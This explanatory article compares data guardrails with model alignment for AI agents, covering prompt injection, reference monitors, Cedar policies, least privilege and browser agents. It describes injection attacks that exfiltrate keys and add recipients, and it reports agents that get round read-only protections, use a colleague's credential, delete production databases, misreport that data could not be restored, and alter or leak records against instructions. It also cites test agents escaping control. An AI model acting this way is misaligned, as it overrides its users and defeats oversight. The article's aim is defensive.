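# Data guardrails for AI agents and how they relate to the alignment of the model

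## Agents, the data they handle, and two ways to restrain them

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop. The model chooses an action, ordinary software carries it out and returns the result, and the cycle repeats until the task is complete. Companies now connect agents to mailboxes, customer databases and source code. The agents can therefore read confidential material and send messages, even though nobody wrote their steps in advance.

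There are two ways to restrain an agent. Through model-level alignment, developers train the model so that it tends to behave well, including in whom it obeys and what it keeps confidential. The people who deploy the agent can also use data guardrails, which are controls around the model that limit, check or record what the agent does with data. The two are easy to confuse because they often produce the same visible result, such as a confidential file staying where it is, but they fail in different ways.

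### The agent loop

Take an assistant with access to a company's mail and customer records. A finance manager asks it to send the quarterly summary to a named outside auditor. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, sets out the cycle for Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent, and an office assistant would go through much the same steps:

1. The agent software assembles a prompt. It contains standing instructions, a list of the available tools with the arguments each one accepts, a few facts about the environment, and the manager's request.
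2. The software sends the prompt to the model, which processes it as a sequence of tokens (integers that stand for pieces of text) and generates new tokens.
3. The output is either a message for the user or a tool call. A tool call is a structured request to read, write, send or run something, for example to search the mailbox for the quarter's figures.
4. If the output is a tool call, the software executes it.
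5. The software appends the call and its result to the prompt and queries the model again. The loop ends when the model produces a message with no further tool call.

Each new prompt begins with the previous one, so the text grows with every step, and a single request can lead to hundreds of tool calls. When the text grows too long for the model to process at once, Codex replaces it with a condensed version. An email that the assistant opened early on is therefore still in the prompt, whole or condensed, when the assistant drafts the message to the auditor.

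The model only produces text, and it cannot open a file or send a message by itself. *Bounded Autonomy for Enterprise AI* (Sohail and Haider, 2026) bases its architecture on this limit. The model interprets what the user wants and proposes an action, and the company's application executes it only under the application's own rules. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper from researchers at Google, Nvidia and several universities, uses the term "action boundary" for the interfaces through which an agent acts, such as file access, command execution and network traffic. A guardrail has to cover all of these interfaces to be of much use, but it is easy to miss one. For example, the prompt for Codex describes a sandbox (a confined environment for running commands) that covers only the built-in shell tool, so tools from outside servers have to enforce their own limits.

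### One stream of text

Each item in a Codex prompt has a role, and Bolin lists four, from highest to lowest priority: system, developer, user, and assistant. Many agents also have a role for tool output, which marks it as information the model should use but never obey. However, the model receives the labels and the text they label as one sequence of tokens.

Databases once had a similar problem. An attacker could type a command into a web form and the database would run it. Parameterised queries fixed that by ensuring that the database engine never interprets a submitted value as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C explains for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre that a language model has no such internal division between data and commands to enforce, because it only predicts the next token from the text so far.

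In *indirect prompt injection*, an attacker exploits this by planting instructions in content the agent will read, to redirect it from its user's task. David C describes a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's software to approve it for interview. The applicant needs no access to the software. In the auditor task, the planted line could be in any customer's email.

To find the cause of prompt injection, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, trained small classifiers to recognise, from a model's internal activations, which role tag surrounded a piece of text. The training text was identical under every tag, so the classifiers could not rely on wording. When an entire conversation was then wrapped in user tags, passages in the style of the model's own reasoning still registered as reasoning at 85%, compared with 2% for user text.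 That test used one open-weight model, but in several models, text that sounded like a user's message mostly registered as the user's even inside tool tags. This role confusion also predicted the success rate of 1,000 attempts to make agents send out data, which rose from 2% where confusion was lowest to 70% where it was highest.

Developers can still make a model more likely to keep instructions and data apart by training it to rank its instructions above anything in the data, and by marking untrusted passages as such. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes delimiters, role labels and written warnings as useful engineering but not a hard security boundary. Whether any model could separate instructions from data reliably is an open question. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* conjectures, without proof, that persistent attackers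 will always get past separation that depends on the model.

The same paper points out that agents often should follow instructions they come across. An agent learns to use an unfamiliar service from its documentation, and an auditor may write back to ask for a different file format. A rule against acting on anything in a tool result would stop the attack, but it would also keep the agent from doing much of its work.

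### Disposition and ability

*Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026) divides controls into intrinsic ones, which shape what a model is disposed to do, and external ones, which limit what the agent is able to do. Training is an intrinsic control. It might make the assistant very unlikely to mail the customer ledger to a stranger, but that disposition could still fail in an unusual situation. A mail gateway that sends only to the auditor's address is an external control. It makes mailing the ledger to a stranger through that gateway impossible, unless the rule is wrong, but the ledger could still leave by another route.

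A system prompt, the standing instructions that a deployer writes for the model, belongs with disposition. It resembles an external control in that the deployer can change it without retraining the model, but an instruction such as "never send customer records outside the company" takes effect only if the model acts on it. Lim and Neo (2026) tested something similar in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*. They had a second model continue each of 100 real coding sessions in the user's place, and made a file that the agent needed to edit read-only. All three models they tested sometimes got round the protection. When a project's instruction file expressly forbade that, GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro stopped doing so entirely, but Kimi K3 carried on. The read-only setting was an external control, but a weak one, because the agent could switch it off.

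A separate classifier is the most debatable case. In the "auto mode" of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a second model reviews proposed actions and can block them before they run (Anthropic, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*). Hyland-Wood and colleagues count learned classifiers as intrinsic controls, which makes sense if controls are grouped by the kind of guarantee they give, because a classifier's judgment may be wrong, much as the agent's may. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* makes the same objection to using safety models this way and calls them "unpredictably probabilistic". Yet the classifier sits outside the agent's model and can stop an action the agent has already chosen, so it counts as a data guardrail. Its enforcement is soft, because it relies on a learned judgment that can err, while the gateway's fixed rule is hard enforcement, because it is deterministic code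 that the model's output cannot override.

A model's refusal keeps data in place as a block would, but it depends on the model's disposition, and the model may not refuse next time. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes repeated runs of GPT-5.5 in a simulated scenario on the laptop of a founder who is winding up a startup. In one run, the model sent investors a payout notice with a figure that the lawyer had not approved, and later removed the line that recorded a $35,000 transfer to the founder. In another run, it refused to send the notice, saying that the figure would materially understate the payout.

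### Four reasons an agent mishandles data

Anthropic lists four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action, and each of them has a counterpart in the handling of data.

The first is overeager action. The agent understands the goal and works towards it, but goes beyond what the user authorised. In one case from Anthropic's internal incident log, an agent uploaded an engineer's GitHub access token to an internal computing cluster. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) classes such behaviour as a failure of authorisation, not capability, since the agent may well finish the job. It is uncommon in any one session. Lim and Neo tested models in a situation where the agent's own credential fails and a colleague's valid one is in a nearby file. The models used the colleague's credential in 1% to 6% of sessions. A company that runs thousands of sessions a week would see such behaviour fairly often.

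An agent can also make an honest mistake. Sohail and Haider put an agent through 25 trials in a working business application with some of their safety layers switched off, and twice it changed the wrong record. The user had permission to make such a change and the request was well formed, so the application's own checks had no reason to reject it. The sample is small and Sohail and Haider were testing their own product, but the failure doesn't depend on either fact, because access rules control who may edit a record and can't detect that the agent has picked the wrong customer.

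In prompt injection, an attacker places instructions in content that the agent reads. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes an attack on Claude Code in which instructions in a code file led the agent to read secret keys from a configuration file. The agent then sent them out through `ping`, a network command that the product allowed without human approval. Sending data to a party not entitled to it is called exfiltration.

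That leaves the misaligned model, which pursues a goal of its own. Lynch and colleagues describe a further run of the founder scenario in which GPT-5.5 worked out what the $35,000 was and passed facts from the founder's files to the lawyer over Slack. The founder told it to stop taking actions, but it then wrote to warn the investors. Many readers will partly approve, because the founder was cheating those investors. Still, the agent released its user's files on its own judgment and against an instruction, and no company could base a confidentiality rule on that behavior. A year earlier, Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* described models that leaked confidential documents to a competitor. Models in those experiments often disobeyed direct commands not to do harm.

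Both sets of results come from simulations designed to find problems, and Anthropic's auto mode post reported no misalignment in practice. But in July 2026, OpenAI agents under test escaped the company's control and attacked the AI company Hugging Face, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). No outsider was directing the agents. They were pursuing their evaluation tasks, so the attack could also be called overeager action on a very large scale.

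In a single incident, an agent can both act without permission and be wrong. Mann reported in *Inside Meta, a Rogue AI Agent Triggers Security Alert* that an agent at Meta acted without approval and that sensitive company and user data then became visible to employees who weren't authorised to see it. According to ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent*, an employee used the agent to analyse a colleague's technical question on an internal forum. The agent gave a flawed answer without permission, and an engineer who acted on it exposed the data for over two hours. Because the engineer made the change that exposed the data, a check on the agent's own access to that data would probably have had nothing to block.

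Anthropic prescribes the same defence in all four cases, which is to block the action, so the cause matters less for a guardrail than for training. It matters a great deal in training because resisting planted instructions and asking before using a colleague's credential are different lessons.

### Where the auditor's summary crosses a boundary

*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) works through a task very similar to the auditor's summary and marks four points where the task needs a separate authorisation.

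| Point | In the auditor task | What needs authorisation |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | The assistant searches mail and customer records for the quarter's figures | Access to those records |
| Processing by another service | It sends the figures to a hosted analysis tool | Disclosure of the figures to that service |
| Delegation | It hands the draft to a second agent for review | Sharing the draft with that agent |
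| Release | It mails the summary to the auditor | This content, to this recipient, with any approval the company requires |

Permission to handle data at one point does not carry over to the next. The assistant may be allowed to read a customer's file but not to transmit it. The agent's method also determines which points arise. If it does the calculations on the company's own machines, for example, no hosted service receives the figures.

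The mixing of instructions and data becomes a practical problem when the assistant releases data. Suppose the company directory lists Alice as the auditor's contact, and a retrieved document contains an instruction to copy in Bob. Both appear as text in the prompt, but according to Zhou and Zhang's analysis, the directory entry fills in a detail within the permission the manager gave, while the instruction would add a recipient the manager never approved.

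Any of the four causes could produce a wrong message. An overeager assistant attaches the full customer ledger because the auditor might find it useful. A mistaken one picks another auditor with a similar name. One following a planted instruction adds Bob, and a misaligned one writes to someone for reasons of its own. In every case the mail server receives a well-formed request, and it will deliver the message unless somebody has given it a rule about recipients and content.

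## The difference between enforcing a rule and asking the model to follow it

In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a live database after its user, Jason Lemkin, had told it to change nothing. Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was testing the agent by building an app with it. According to Fortune (2025), the deletion wiped out data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies during a "code and action freeze".

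The freeze consisted only of instructions. According to an account on SaaStr, Replit's product had no way to enforce one. The app used a single database for both development and production (live use), so the agent could write directly to live data. It is harder to establish how clearly Lemkin phrased the order. SaaStr's account mentions eleven warnings in capital letters about the freeze, but The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) quotes Lemkin on the eleven warnings just after describing a different fault, in which the agent filled a database with fictional people. The Stack adds that Lemkin did not post the exact prompts. The wording probably matters less than the agent's permissions, which would have allowed the deletion whatever Lemkin had typed.

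The agent also told Lemkin that the database could not be restored, but he recovered the data with Replit's rollback function. According to TechTarget, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the agent had lacked access to the right internal documentation. On July 20, Lemkin tried to freeze changes again, and the agent violated that freeze too.

Masad announced that Replit would automatically separate development and production databases, improve rollbacks and add a mode in which the agent can only plan and chat. According to Replit's current documentation, the agent cannot modify the production database and reads it through a read-only copy. This prevents the agent from deleting production data directly, as it did in July, but two narrower risks remain. If the agent removes a table from the development database, Replit also removes it from the production database when the user publishes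 the app, although it flags changes that could destroy data and waits for the user's approval. The published app's code, much of which the agent writes, also runs against the production database, so a faulty delete function could still do damage.

### Concrete and fuzzy rules, soft and hard enforcement

In *From Alignment to Access Control* (2026), IBM researcher Baracaldo uses the Replit deletion to show what happens when developers choose the wrong kind of enforcement. The paper defines a policy as a set of specified requirements that a machine can enforce. A law such as the EU's data protection regulation becomes a policy only after people have broken it down into such requirements.

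Baracaldo places policies on two scales. One describes how precisely a rule is defined, from concrete to fuzzy, and the other runs from soft to hard enforcement. The table places four policies on both scales.

| Policy | Definition | Suitable enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Deny writes to the production database | Concrete | Hard: an access-control engine refuses the command |
| Remove identity numbers from text | Concrete | Hard: a pattern match finds digits in the official format, and a softer, approximate match can look for variants |
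| Prevent hateful speech | Fuzzy | Soft: a trained classifier judges the text, and a hard list of forbidden words can catch the plainest cases |
| Avoid sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) | Fuzzy | Soft: developers adjust the model's internal activations while it runs |

Hard enforcement guarantees that the software applies the rule as written, but the rule may not capture what its author wanted. A pattern for US social security numbers will miss a number spelled out in words, and it may delete an invoice number with the same format. Baracaldo's example also uses pattern matching for people's names, which seems optimistic, because no pattern can distinguish the surname Price from the word "price".

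Soft enforcement is reasonable for a problem like sycophancy, because nobody has a deterministic test for it and a soft mechanism is the best that developers can do. Baracaldo criticizes developers who rely on the prompt alone to enforce a concrete rule when a hard mechanism is available. The paper calls this "Pretty Please" enforcement. It is popular because it is easy. A developer can attempt to enforce any policy by adding a sentence to a prompt.

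Such a rule can fail without an attacker. Baracaldo cites evidence that an ordinary error, such as a missing file, can lead an agent to take dangerous actions, including bypassing access controls. In an attack called FragFuse, researchers split a forbidden instruction into pieces and mixed them with harmless content in an agent's long-term memory. The attack defeated access rules in the prompts of four agents, as well as three systems that use language models to guard other agents.

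Asking the model to follow a rule can help. In Lim and Neo's tests, the written prohibition had some effect on two of the three models. Baracaldo accepts that prompts are useful for guiding an agent, and an agent given the rule will presumably waste less time on actions the system will block. But a written prohibition is too unreliable to protect a database if it affects only two of three models.

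Baracaldo attributes the Replit deletion to "Pretty Please" enforcement. That seems right about the product but less fair to Lemkin. "Do not write to this database" is about as concrete as a rule can be, but Replit gave its users no stronger way to apply it than typing it into the conversation.

### The reference monitor

Hard enforcement of access rules goes back to *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share the same computers. Anderson's panel worried most about a malicious user who already had legitimate access and could run any program. A barrier around the computer would not stop such a user, so the panel proposed controlling every reference a program makes to data or to other programs.

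An agent that has read planted instructions is already inside the system with valid credentials, and nobody can be sure what it will do next. A *reference monitor* doesn't have to predict this, because it enforces a list of which subjects (users and programs) may do what to which objects (files, devices and other programs), whatever the program's purpose.

Anderson set three requirements for the mechanism that does the checking:

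- It must be tamper-proof. A program that can alter the monitor can remove the protection.
- The system must invoke it every time. If some programs may skip the check, those programs become part of the security mechanism and must meet the same standards.
- It must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. Otherwise nobody can know that it works in every case.

Anderson applied these requirements to GCOS III, a commercial operating system of the time. The hardware confined each user's program to its area of memory, but it suspended this check during most of the operating system's own work, including work for users. The operating system itself could be counted as the monitor, but its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were far too many to verify.

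*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) turned similar ideas into general design principles. One of them, complete mediation, requires a check of authority on every access to every object, according to a summary of the paper. The paper also explains that protection mechanisms need to be simple because people have to inspect the code line by line to find mistakes that open unwanted paths. Normal use doesn't reveal these mistakes, since normal users don't try improper paths. Another principle, fail-safe defaults, refuses access unless the designer has listed it as permitted. If the designer forgets a case, the result is an inconvenience rather than the gap that would be left by listing only what is forbidden.

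Several controls for agents do not meet Anderson's requirements. The read-only setting in Lim and Neo's tests was not tamper-proof, and the Codex sandbox does not check every action. A language model that reviews another model's actions is far too large to test completely, even if it is placed where it sees every action.

Separating databases may not protect them if the restrictions don't cover every way an agent can reach them. Cyber Security News' *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026) describes an agent doing a routine task at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. The agent was working in a staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing, when it ran into a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at the company's hosting provider. That single call removed the production database and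 the volume's backups, because the agent could still reach an interface that controlled both environments.

### One tool call, step by step

Current systems usually divide the monitor's work between components. Baracaldo describes an enforcement point, which intercepts an action, and a decision point, which rules on it after consulting a store of policies. In the auditor task, the call that emails the quarterly summary to Alice would pass through the components like this:

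1. The model generates a call to the email tool, with Alice's address and the summary as an attachment.
2. The enforcement point intercepts the call before the email tool receives it. It sends the decision point the facts of the request: which agent is acting, for whom, on which document, and with which recipients.
3. The decision point retrieves the policies that apply from the store and evaluates them. If two policies conflict, it applies a fixed rule about which one prevails.
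4. It returns a grant or a denial. It can attach an obligation to the answer, for example that someone must record the disclosure.
5. The enforcement point carries out any obligation and passes the call to the email tool, or it blocks the call.

The model takes part only in step 1. It can argue that Bob urgently needs a copy too, but the decision point has no input for that argument. Keeping these parts separate also lets the company change a rule in the store without changing the agent or the email tool. Linux has a similar arrangement, in which hooks at critical points in the operating system's core call whichever security module the administrator has installed.

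*Architecting Secure AI Agents* (Xiang, Zagieboylo et al., 2026) proposes an architecture that lets the agent continue after a denial. When the enforcement point denies an action, it reports the refusal to the model, which can then try another action. This keeps one denied action from ending a long task. It also gives the agent repeated chances to find a route that the rules don't cover, so the design is safe only to the extent that the rules are complete.

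### A policy as a function

Xiang and colleagues also define a policy mathematically. They write one step of an agent's work as e = (a, I, O), where a is the action, I is the set of objects it takes as input, and O is the set of objects it produces. A policy is then a function π that gives a yes-or-no answer about a proposed step, in light of the steps so far:

π(e₁, …, eₜ₋₁ ; eₜ) = 1 if the agent may take step eₜ, and 0 if it may not.

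A run complies with the policy only if every step gets a 1. The history matters because the same step can be harmless in one run and dangerous in another. For example, an email to an outside address may be harmless if the agent has read only public price lists, but it could leak salary data if the agent has just opened the payroll folder.

Companies can write such functions in ordinary code or in a language made for the purpose. Here is a short policy for the auditor task in Cedar, a policy language from Amazon:

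```
permit (
  principal == Agent::"finance-assistant",
  action == Action::"sendEmail",
  resource == Document::"quarterly-summary"
)
when { context.recipients == ["alice@auditor.example"] };

forbid (
  principal == Agent::"finance-assistant",
  action == Action::"sendEmail",
  resource
)
when { context.foldersRead.contains("payroll") };
```

The `permit` rule lets the assistant send the summary only to Alice. If a planted instruction adds Bob, the recipients no longer match the rule, and Cedar denies the message because no other rule permits it. Denying by default is the fail-safe default that Saltzer and Schroeder recommended. The `forbid` rule overrides the permission and blocks all email from the assistant once it has opened the payroll folder. Cedar evaluates each request separately and stores nothing about earlier ones, so the enforcement point has to keep a list of the folders the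 assistant has opened and send it with each request.

This policy still has a large hole because it checks the document's name but not its contents, which the assistant writes. If the assistant pastes the full customer ledger into the summary, both rules let the email through.

### What a monitor cannot enforce

A better rule might close some of that hole, but part of the difficulty would remain under any rule of this kind. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) studies monitors that watch a program's steps and stop the program when its next step would break the policy. For example, a monitor that forbids sending any message after reading a file needs only two states. It starts in "no file read" and moves to "file read" when the program reads a file. The second state doesn't permit sending, so the monitor stops the program if it tries to send a message. The payroll rule works the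 same way, except that it blocks the email and leaves the agent running.

Schneider proved that such monitors can enforce only *safety properties*, which are policies that forbid some specified bad thing from ever happening. A safety property meets three conditions. Whether a run complies depends on that run alone. Once a run has broken the rule, nothing later can undo the violation. And every violation can be detected after a finite number of steps. "Never email anyone but Alice" meets all three conditions, but some policies a company might reasonably want do not.

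If the rule is that the auditor must eventually receive the summary, the monitor can never declare it broken, because the assistant could still send the summary at the next step, however long it has delayed. In Schneider's example, a seller has taken a customer's payment. A monitor can stop the seller from doing anything except delivering the service, but the seller can respond by doing nothing. Setting a deadline in seconds turns the rule into a safety property, but the monitor still can't enforce it because it can't stop time from passing. It can, however, enforce a limit on the number of steps the program takes before it delivers.

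Companies can solve part of this problem by letting the system act as well as block. If every disclosure needs a log entry, the enforcement point can write the entry itself, as in step 5 above, so nobody has to rely on the agent to do it.

Secrecy is harder to enforce. Suppose the assistant has read that a customer is about to go bankrupt, and it can end its summary for the auditor with either "Kind regards" or "Best wishes". Both are harmless in themselves, but if the assistant uses "Best wishes" only when a customer is in trouble, the ending reveals the trouble to anyone who knows the code. A monitor that observes only this email cannot detect the leak, because the leak depends on what the assistant would have written if the customer had been solvent. The policy "no information about the customer reaches the auditor" therefore concerns a set of possible runs, but Schneider's monitors observe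 only one run.

A monitor can still prevent the leak by enforcing a stricter rule that blocks every message the assistant tries to send after reading about the customer. But this rule also blocks harmless messages, including the summary. Designers of agents that handle confidential data constantly face this trade-off, because the useful messages are often the ones that draw on the data.

The monitor also has to allow or refuse each request without information about what the assistant will do next. After opening the ledger, the assistant might calculate a total or mail the whole file to a stranger. The monitor must therefore either refuse a read that may be innocent or allow it and rely on a later check.

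Schneider's results also assume that the monitor sees every relevant step and that the program cannot interfere with the monitor, which are two of Anderson's requirements. Schneider warned that a program might have many ways to send a message, some deep in the system, and that whoever writes the rule has to find them all. The attack on Claude Code described earlier used `ping`, which a rule against sending secrets would have missed if it covered only email and web requests.

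### When a language model writes the rules

Nobody can write suitable rules in advance for every task that a general-purpose agent might receive. Conseca, a research system for securing such agents, therefore has a language model, instead of a person, write a policy for the particular context. Deterministic code then checks the agent's actions against the policy. Baracaldo discusses Conseca among the systems that depend on chance, because the model may write a different policy on another occasion.

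When a model writes the rule and code enforces it, the enforcement is hard, but the rule is only as reliable as the model that wrote it. Suppose the manager meant that only Alice should get the summary, but the model writes a rule that permits email to anyone at the auditing firm. The code will apply that rule whatever the agent says, but it will also allow every message to the wrong person at the firm. The protection as a whole can't be more reliable than the rule.

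This is still better than asking a model to judge each action. A written rule stays the same while the agent reads more text, unless something updates it, and a person can inspect it before the task begins. In practice, few people would read a new policy for every request, so being able to inspect it may be only a small advantage.

If the model that writes the rule sees only the manager's request and the company directory, an instruction planted in a customer's email cannot influence the rule, and any mistakes will be accidental. If the model also reads the results of tool calls, an attacker can try to plant text that gets it to loosen the rule. Xiang and colleagues identify this weakness in Progent, a system that lets a model revise an agent's permissions during a task.

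Xiang and colleagues argue that an agent often couldn't finish its work if its policy were fixed before it read anything untrusted. An agent that is debugging a program, for example, can't know at the start which files it will need. They add that this problem rarely shows up in AgentDojo, a popular benchmark, because only 6 of its 97 tasks require a change of plan or policy. They propose that a model should approve changes to the policy but see only narrow, structured information, such as the proposed change itself, and never the raw text of an email. This would make it much harder for an attacker to influence the decision, although the model could still misjudge a change that no attacker had influenced.

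Schneider's work suggests a further safeguard, which is to have several monitors check the same program and let an action go ahead only if all of them allow it. A company can therefore keep a short set of rules written by people and let a model add narrower ones for each task. If the model writes a bad rule, the agent may be unable to do legitimate work, or may have more freedom than the task needs. But the agent still cannot write to the production database if the fixed rules forbid it and cover every route to the database.

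## Limits on which data an agent can reach

An agent cannot leak a record it has never obtained, so limiting its access protects data even if every later check fails. Deciding how much access to give is difficult when nobody knows in advance how the agent will go about its task.

### Authority, permission, grant and approval

Zhou and Zhang distinguish four terms that people often use interchangeably. *Authority* is all the resources a person or program may access and all the effects it may produce. The finance manager's authority might cover the accounts, the customer records and email to anyone. A *permission* is one allowed operation in a policy, such as reading the sales table. A *grant* delegates part of the user's authority to an agent under stated conditions and within the company's limits. An *approval* is an explicit confirmation, by the user or a designated reviewer, that permits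 a sensitive operation or enlarges the grant.

When the manager asks the assistant to send the quarterly summary to the auditor, the request authorizes the assistant to find the figures and send that one document to that one person. It does not give the assistant the manager's authority to write to customers or open the payroll folder. If the assistant turns out to need payroll figures, somebody has to approve that access.

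The grant allows the assistant to write only to the auditor, but if the email tool accepts any address, the assistant can write to anyone. If nothing outside the model enforces the grant, the grant is only an instruction, like Lemkin's code freeze.

The gap can also open when somebody has written the grant down correctly. In an example from Zhou and Zhang, the policy allows the assistant to send the summary to Alice, but the system then issues a credential that carries only a general permission to send mail. The mail service checks that the credential is genuine, which it is, and delivers a message to Bob. To rule this out, every effect that the credentials and checks make possible must be one that the approved policy allows:

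Effects(implementation of P) ⊆ Allowed(P), where P is the approved policy.

An implementation that blocks more than the policy requires still satisfies this condition, at the cost of some useful work.

### Least privilege when the agent makes the plan

*Least privilege* is the principle that a program gets only the permissions its task needs. For an ordinary program, a developer can read the code and list the files it opens. An agent chooses its steps as it works, so the developer can't list those files in advance, which makes it tempting to give the agent broad access. *Agents That Know Too Much* (Lahjouji and Colaco, 2026), a survey of privacy in agents that work with data, observes that agents often hold broader permissions than any single task requires. A misdirected agent can then reach far more data than its current request needs.

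In a database, a company can control access to individual rows and columns based on a person's role, attributes of the requester and the data, or the purpose of the access. An agent could then see invoice amounts for the quarter without customers' names. Files usually have no such internal limits, so an agent that can open a spreadsheet can read all of it.

Even perfect controls leave open the question of what the task needs. Zhou and Zhang compare a plan that processes approved records locally with one that sends a broader dataset to a hosted service. Every permission in the second plan may be indispensable to that plan, so software that only trims permissions to fit a given plan would leave them all in place. Zhou and Zhang therefore apply least privilege to the choice of plan:

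choose π ∈ Π_q(g) such that A(π) ⊆ G

Here Π_q(g) is the set of plans that achieve goal g with at least quality q, A(π) is the set of permissions plan π requires, and G is the set of permissions available under the current grant. If no plan qualifies, the agent can request a larger grant, offer a reduced result or ask the user to clarify.

The formula is hard to apply because there is no common scale for different kinds of exposure. One plan may read very sensitive data locally, while another sends mildly sensitive data to an outside company. The agent may also have to explore before it can tell which plans are possible. Zhou and Zhang suggest authorising limited exploration first and deciding on the plan's permissions afterwards. For the auditor's summary, the assistant might begin with the names of tables and columns but not their contents. That would expose much less, but as Lahjouji and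 Colaco point out, these names still reveal what an organisation records about people.

Another approach is to learn permissions from experience. Abaev, Klimov and colleagues (2026) argue in *AgentGuardian* that people cannot list every legitimate input to a tool, such as every destination that a travel agent might look up. Their system records an agent's runs during a trial period, generalises the inputs into patterns, and then allows only the inputs and sequences of tool calls that fit. It assumes that nothing improper happens during the trial. If the assistant routinely downloaded the whole customer ledger during the trial, the learned policy would presumably allow that too.

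### Whose identity the agent uses

A service has to know who is asking before it can apply any of these permissions. The simplest arrangement is for the agent to act as the user, through the user's own login, so that existing restrictions on the user also apply to the agent. Google says that in its business version of Chrome, an employee who may not access or export certain data cannot do so through an agent either (Berschadski, 2026, *Future Mode Part 2*). This limit is useful but loose, because a finance manager can open a lot of data that has nothing to do with the auditor.

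The alternative is to give the agent its own identity and a credential that identifies whom the agent acts for. The credential is usually a *token*, a piece of data that a service accepts as proof of permission. A token can have a scope, which lists the operations it allows, and an expiry time, after which a stolen copy is useless. The Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, uses such tokens, but Zhou and Zhang describe its scopes as coarse. A coarse scope can allow an agent to send mail, but it can't restrict the agent to sending a particular document to Alice today.

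Delegation adds a further problem. If the assistant asks a second agent to review the draft, it should be able to pass on less access than it has, but never more. Some research systems use *macaroons*, tokens that any holder can narrow and no holder can widen. The issuer starts with a secret key K and a token identifier, and computes a signature with a keyed hash function, HMAC, which is easy to compute and infeasible to reverse:

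s₀ = HMAC(K, identifier)  
sᵢ = HMAC(sᵢ₋₁, cᵢ)

Each cᵢ is an added condition, such as "read only" or "expires at 18:00". The holder passes on the identifier, the conditions and the latest signature, but not the earlier ones. The second agent can add a condition by computing the next signature. It cannot remove one without the previous signature, which it does not have. The service has K, so it can recompute the whole chain and check that every condition holds.

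The cryptography prevents a token's scope from being widened with near certainty, but it does not help if the scope was too broad to begin with. In some of the systems that Zhou and Zhang survey, software selects the initial scope by how closely its meaning matches the task. This match can be wrong, and the cryptography will still enforce the badly chosen scope.

A company can also keep credentials away from the agent. In one design, called SUDP, the user approves a standardised description of an operation. A separate custodian holds the credentials, checks the approval and carries out the matching operation. Under this design, the agent that uploaded an engineer's GitHub token to a computing cluster would have had no token to upload. It could still have asked the custodian for the wrong operation, so the custodian's checks matter as much as keeping the credentials secret.

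A company that changes auditors, for example, may need to withdraw a grant while the agent is working. Revoking the token stops future reads, but it does not remove data already in the agent's prompt, cancel a request that a service has already accepted, or recall a delivered email. If a request has timed out, revocation prevents a retry, but someone must still check with the service to find out whether the first attempt went through.

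Tracking use against a limit is harder when several agents work under one grant of permission. Zhou and Zhang describe an agent with permission to buy one item that delegates to two others, each of which may buy one. Both stay within their limits, but together they buy two. The same could happen with a cap on exported records. The remedy is to keep a shared count and have each agent check it and reserve its portion in one indivisible step before acting.

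### The confused deputy

Norm Hardy described the danger of borrowed permissions in *The Confused Deputy* (1988). Users of a commercial time-sharing system could run a compiler and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler had permission to write to files in its own directory because it kept usage statistics there, but the directory also held the company's billing records. When one user named the billing file, the compiler overwrote it with debugging output.

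The user had no permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, for a different purpose, and the operating system checked only the compiler's permission. The compiler was a deputy for two parties, and its request to open a file didn't show which one it was acting for. Hardy's solution was the *capability*, an unforgeable reference that combines the name of an object with the right to use it. A user would have to give the compiler a capability for the output file, and no ordinary user could supply one for the billing records.

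An agent in a browser is in much the same position as the compiler. Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) notes that such agents get the same access to data and credentials as the user. When a person signs in to a website, the browser stores a cookie that identifies later requests as theirs, and the agent's requests carry the same cookie. *The Agent Clicks Approve* (2026) describes a user who asks an agent to read an update about a billing export and summarise the next steps. The page's author has added a note that an access review is blocking the export and that the agent should choose the default positive option, with a link to a consent page on another site. If the agent approves, it authorises access that the user never mentioned, and the site receives a valid request from a signed-in user.

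Browsers have long used the *same-origin policy* to stop a script from one origin from reading pages of another. An *origin* is the combination of protocol, host name and port in a web address. An agent that reads one site and types into another can carry data across that boundary. Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026), in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, tested seven agentic browsers in January and February 2026. They showed that in ChatGPT Atlas's agent mode, a page could obtain the contents of an embedded page from another site, and the embedded page could obtain the contents of the page around it. OpenAI declined their report because it did not include a complete prompt injection attack. That objection concerns how hard it is to mislead the model, not whether a misled model could get the data.

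Giving the agent a separate identity limits the damage it can do, but only because it then holds fewer tokens. The cause of the problem remains, since an agent with one token for billing and another for mail can still use either because of text it has read. All its instructions arrive in the same prompt.

### Chrome's Agent Origin Sets

Google has designed a limit of this kind for the agent in Chrome. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, describes Agent Origin Sets, which restrict each task to websites that have something to do with it. The browser keeps two sets for each session:

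- **Read-only origins.** The model may receive content from these sites. If a page embeds a frame from a site outside the sets, such as an advertisement, the browser does not send the frame's content to the model.
- **Read-writable origins.** The agent may also click and type on these sites.

For the auditor's summary, the assistant could have read-only access to the accounting site and read-write access to the company's webmail. It could then copy figures into an email but not change the accounts. An instruction to paste the figures into an unrelated site would fail because the assistant would have no access to that site.

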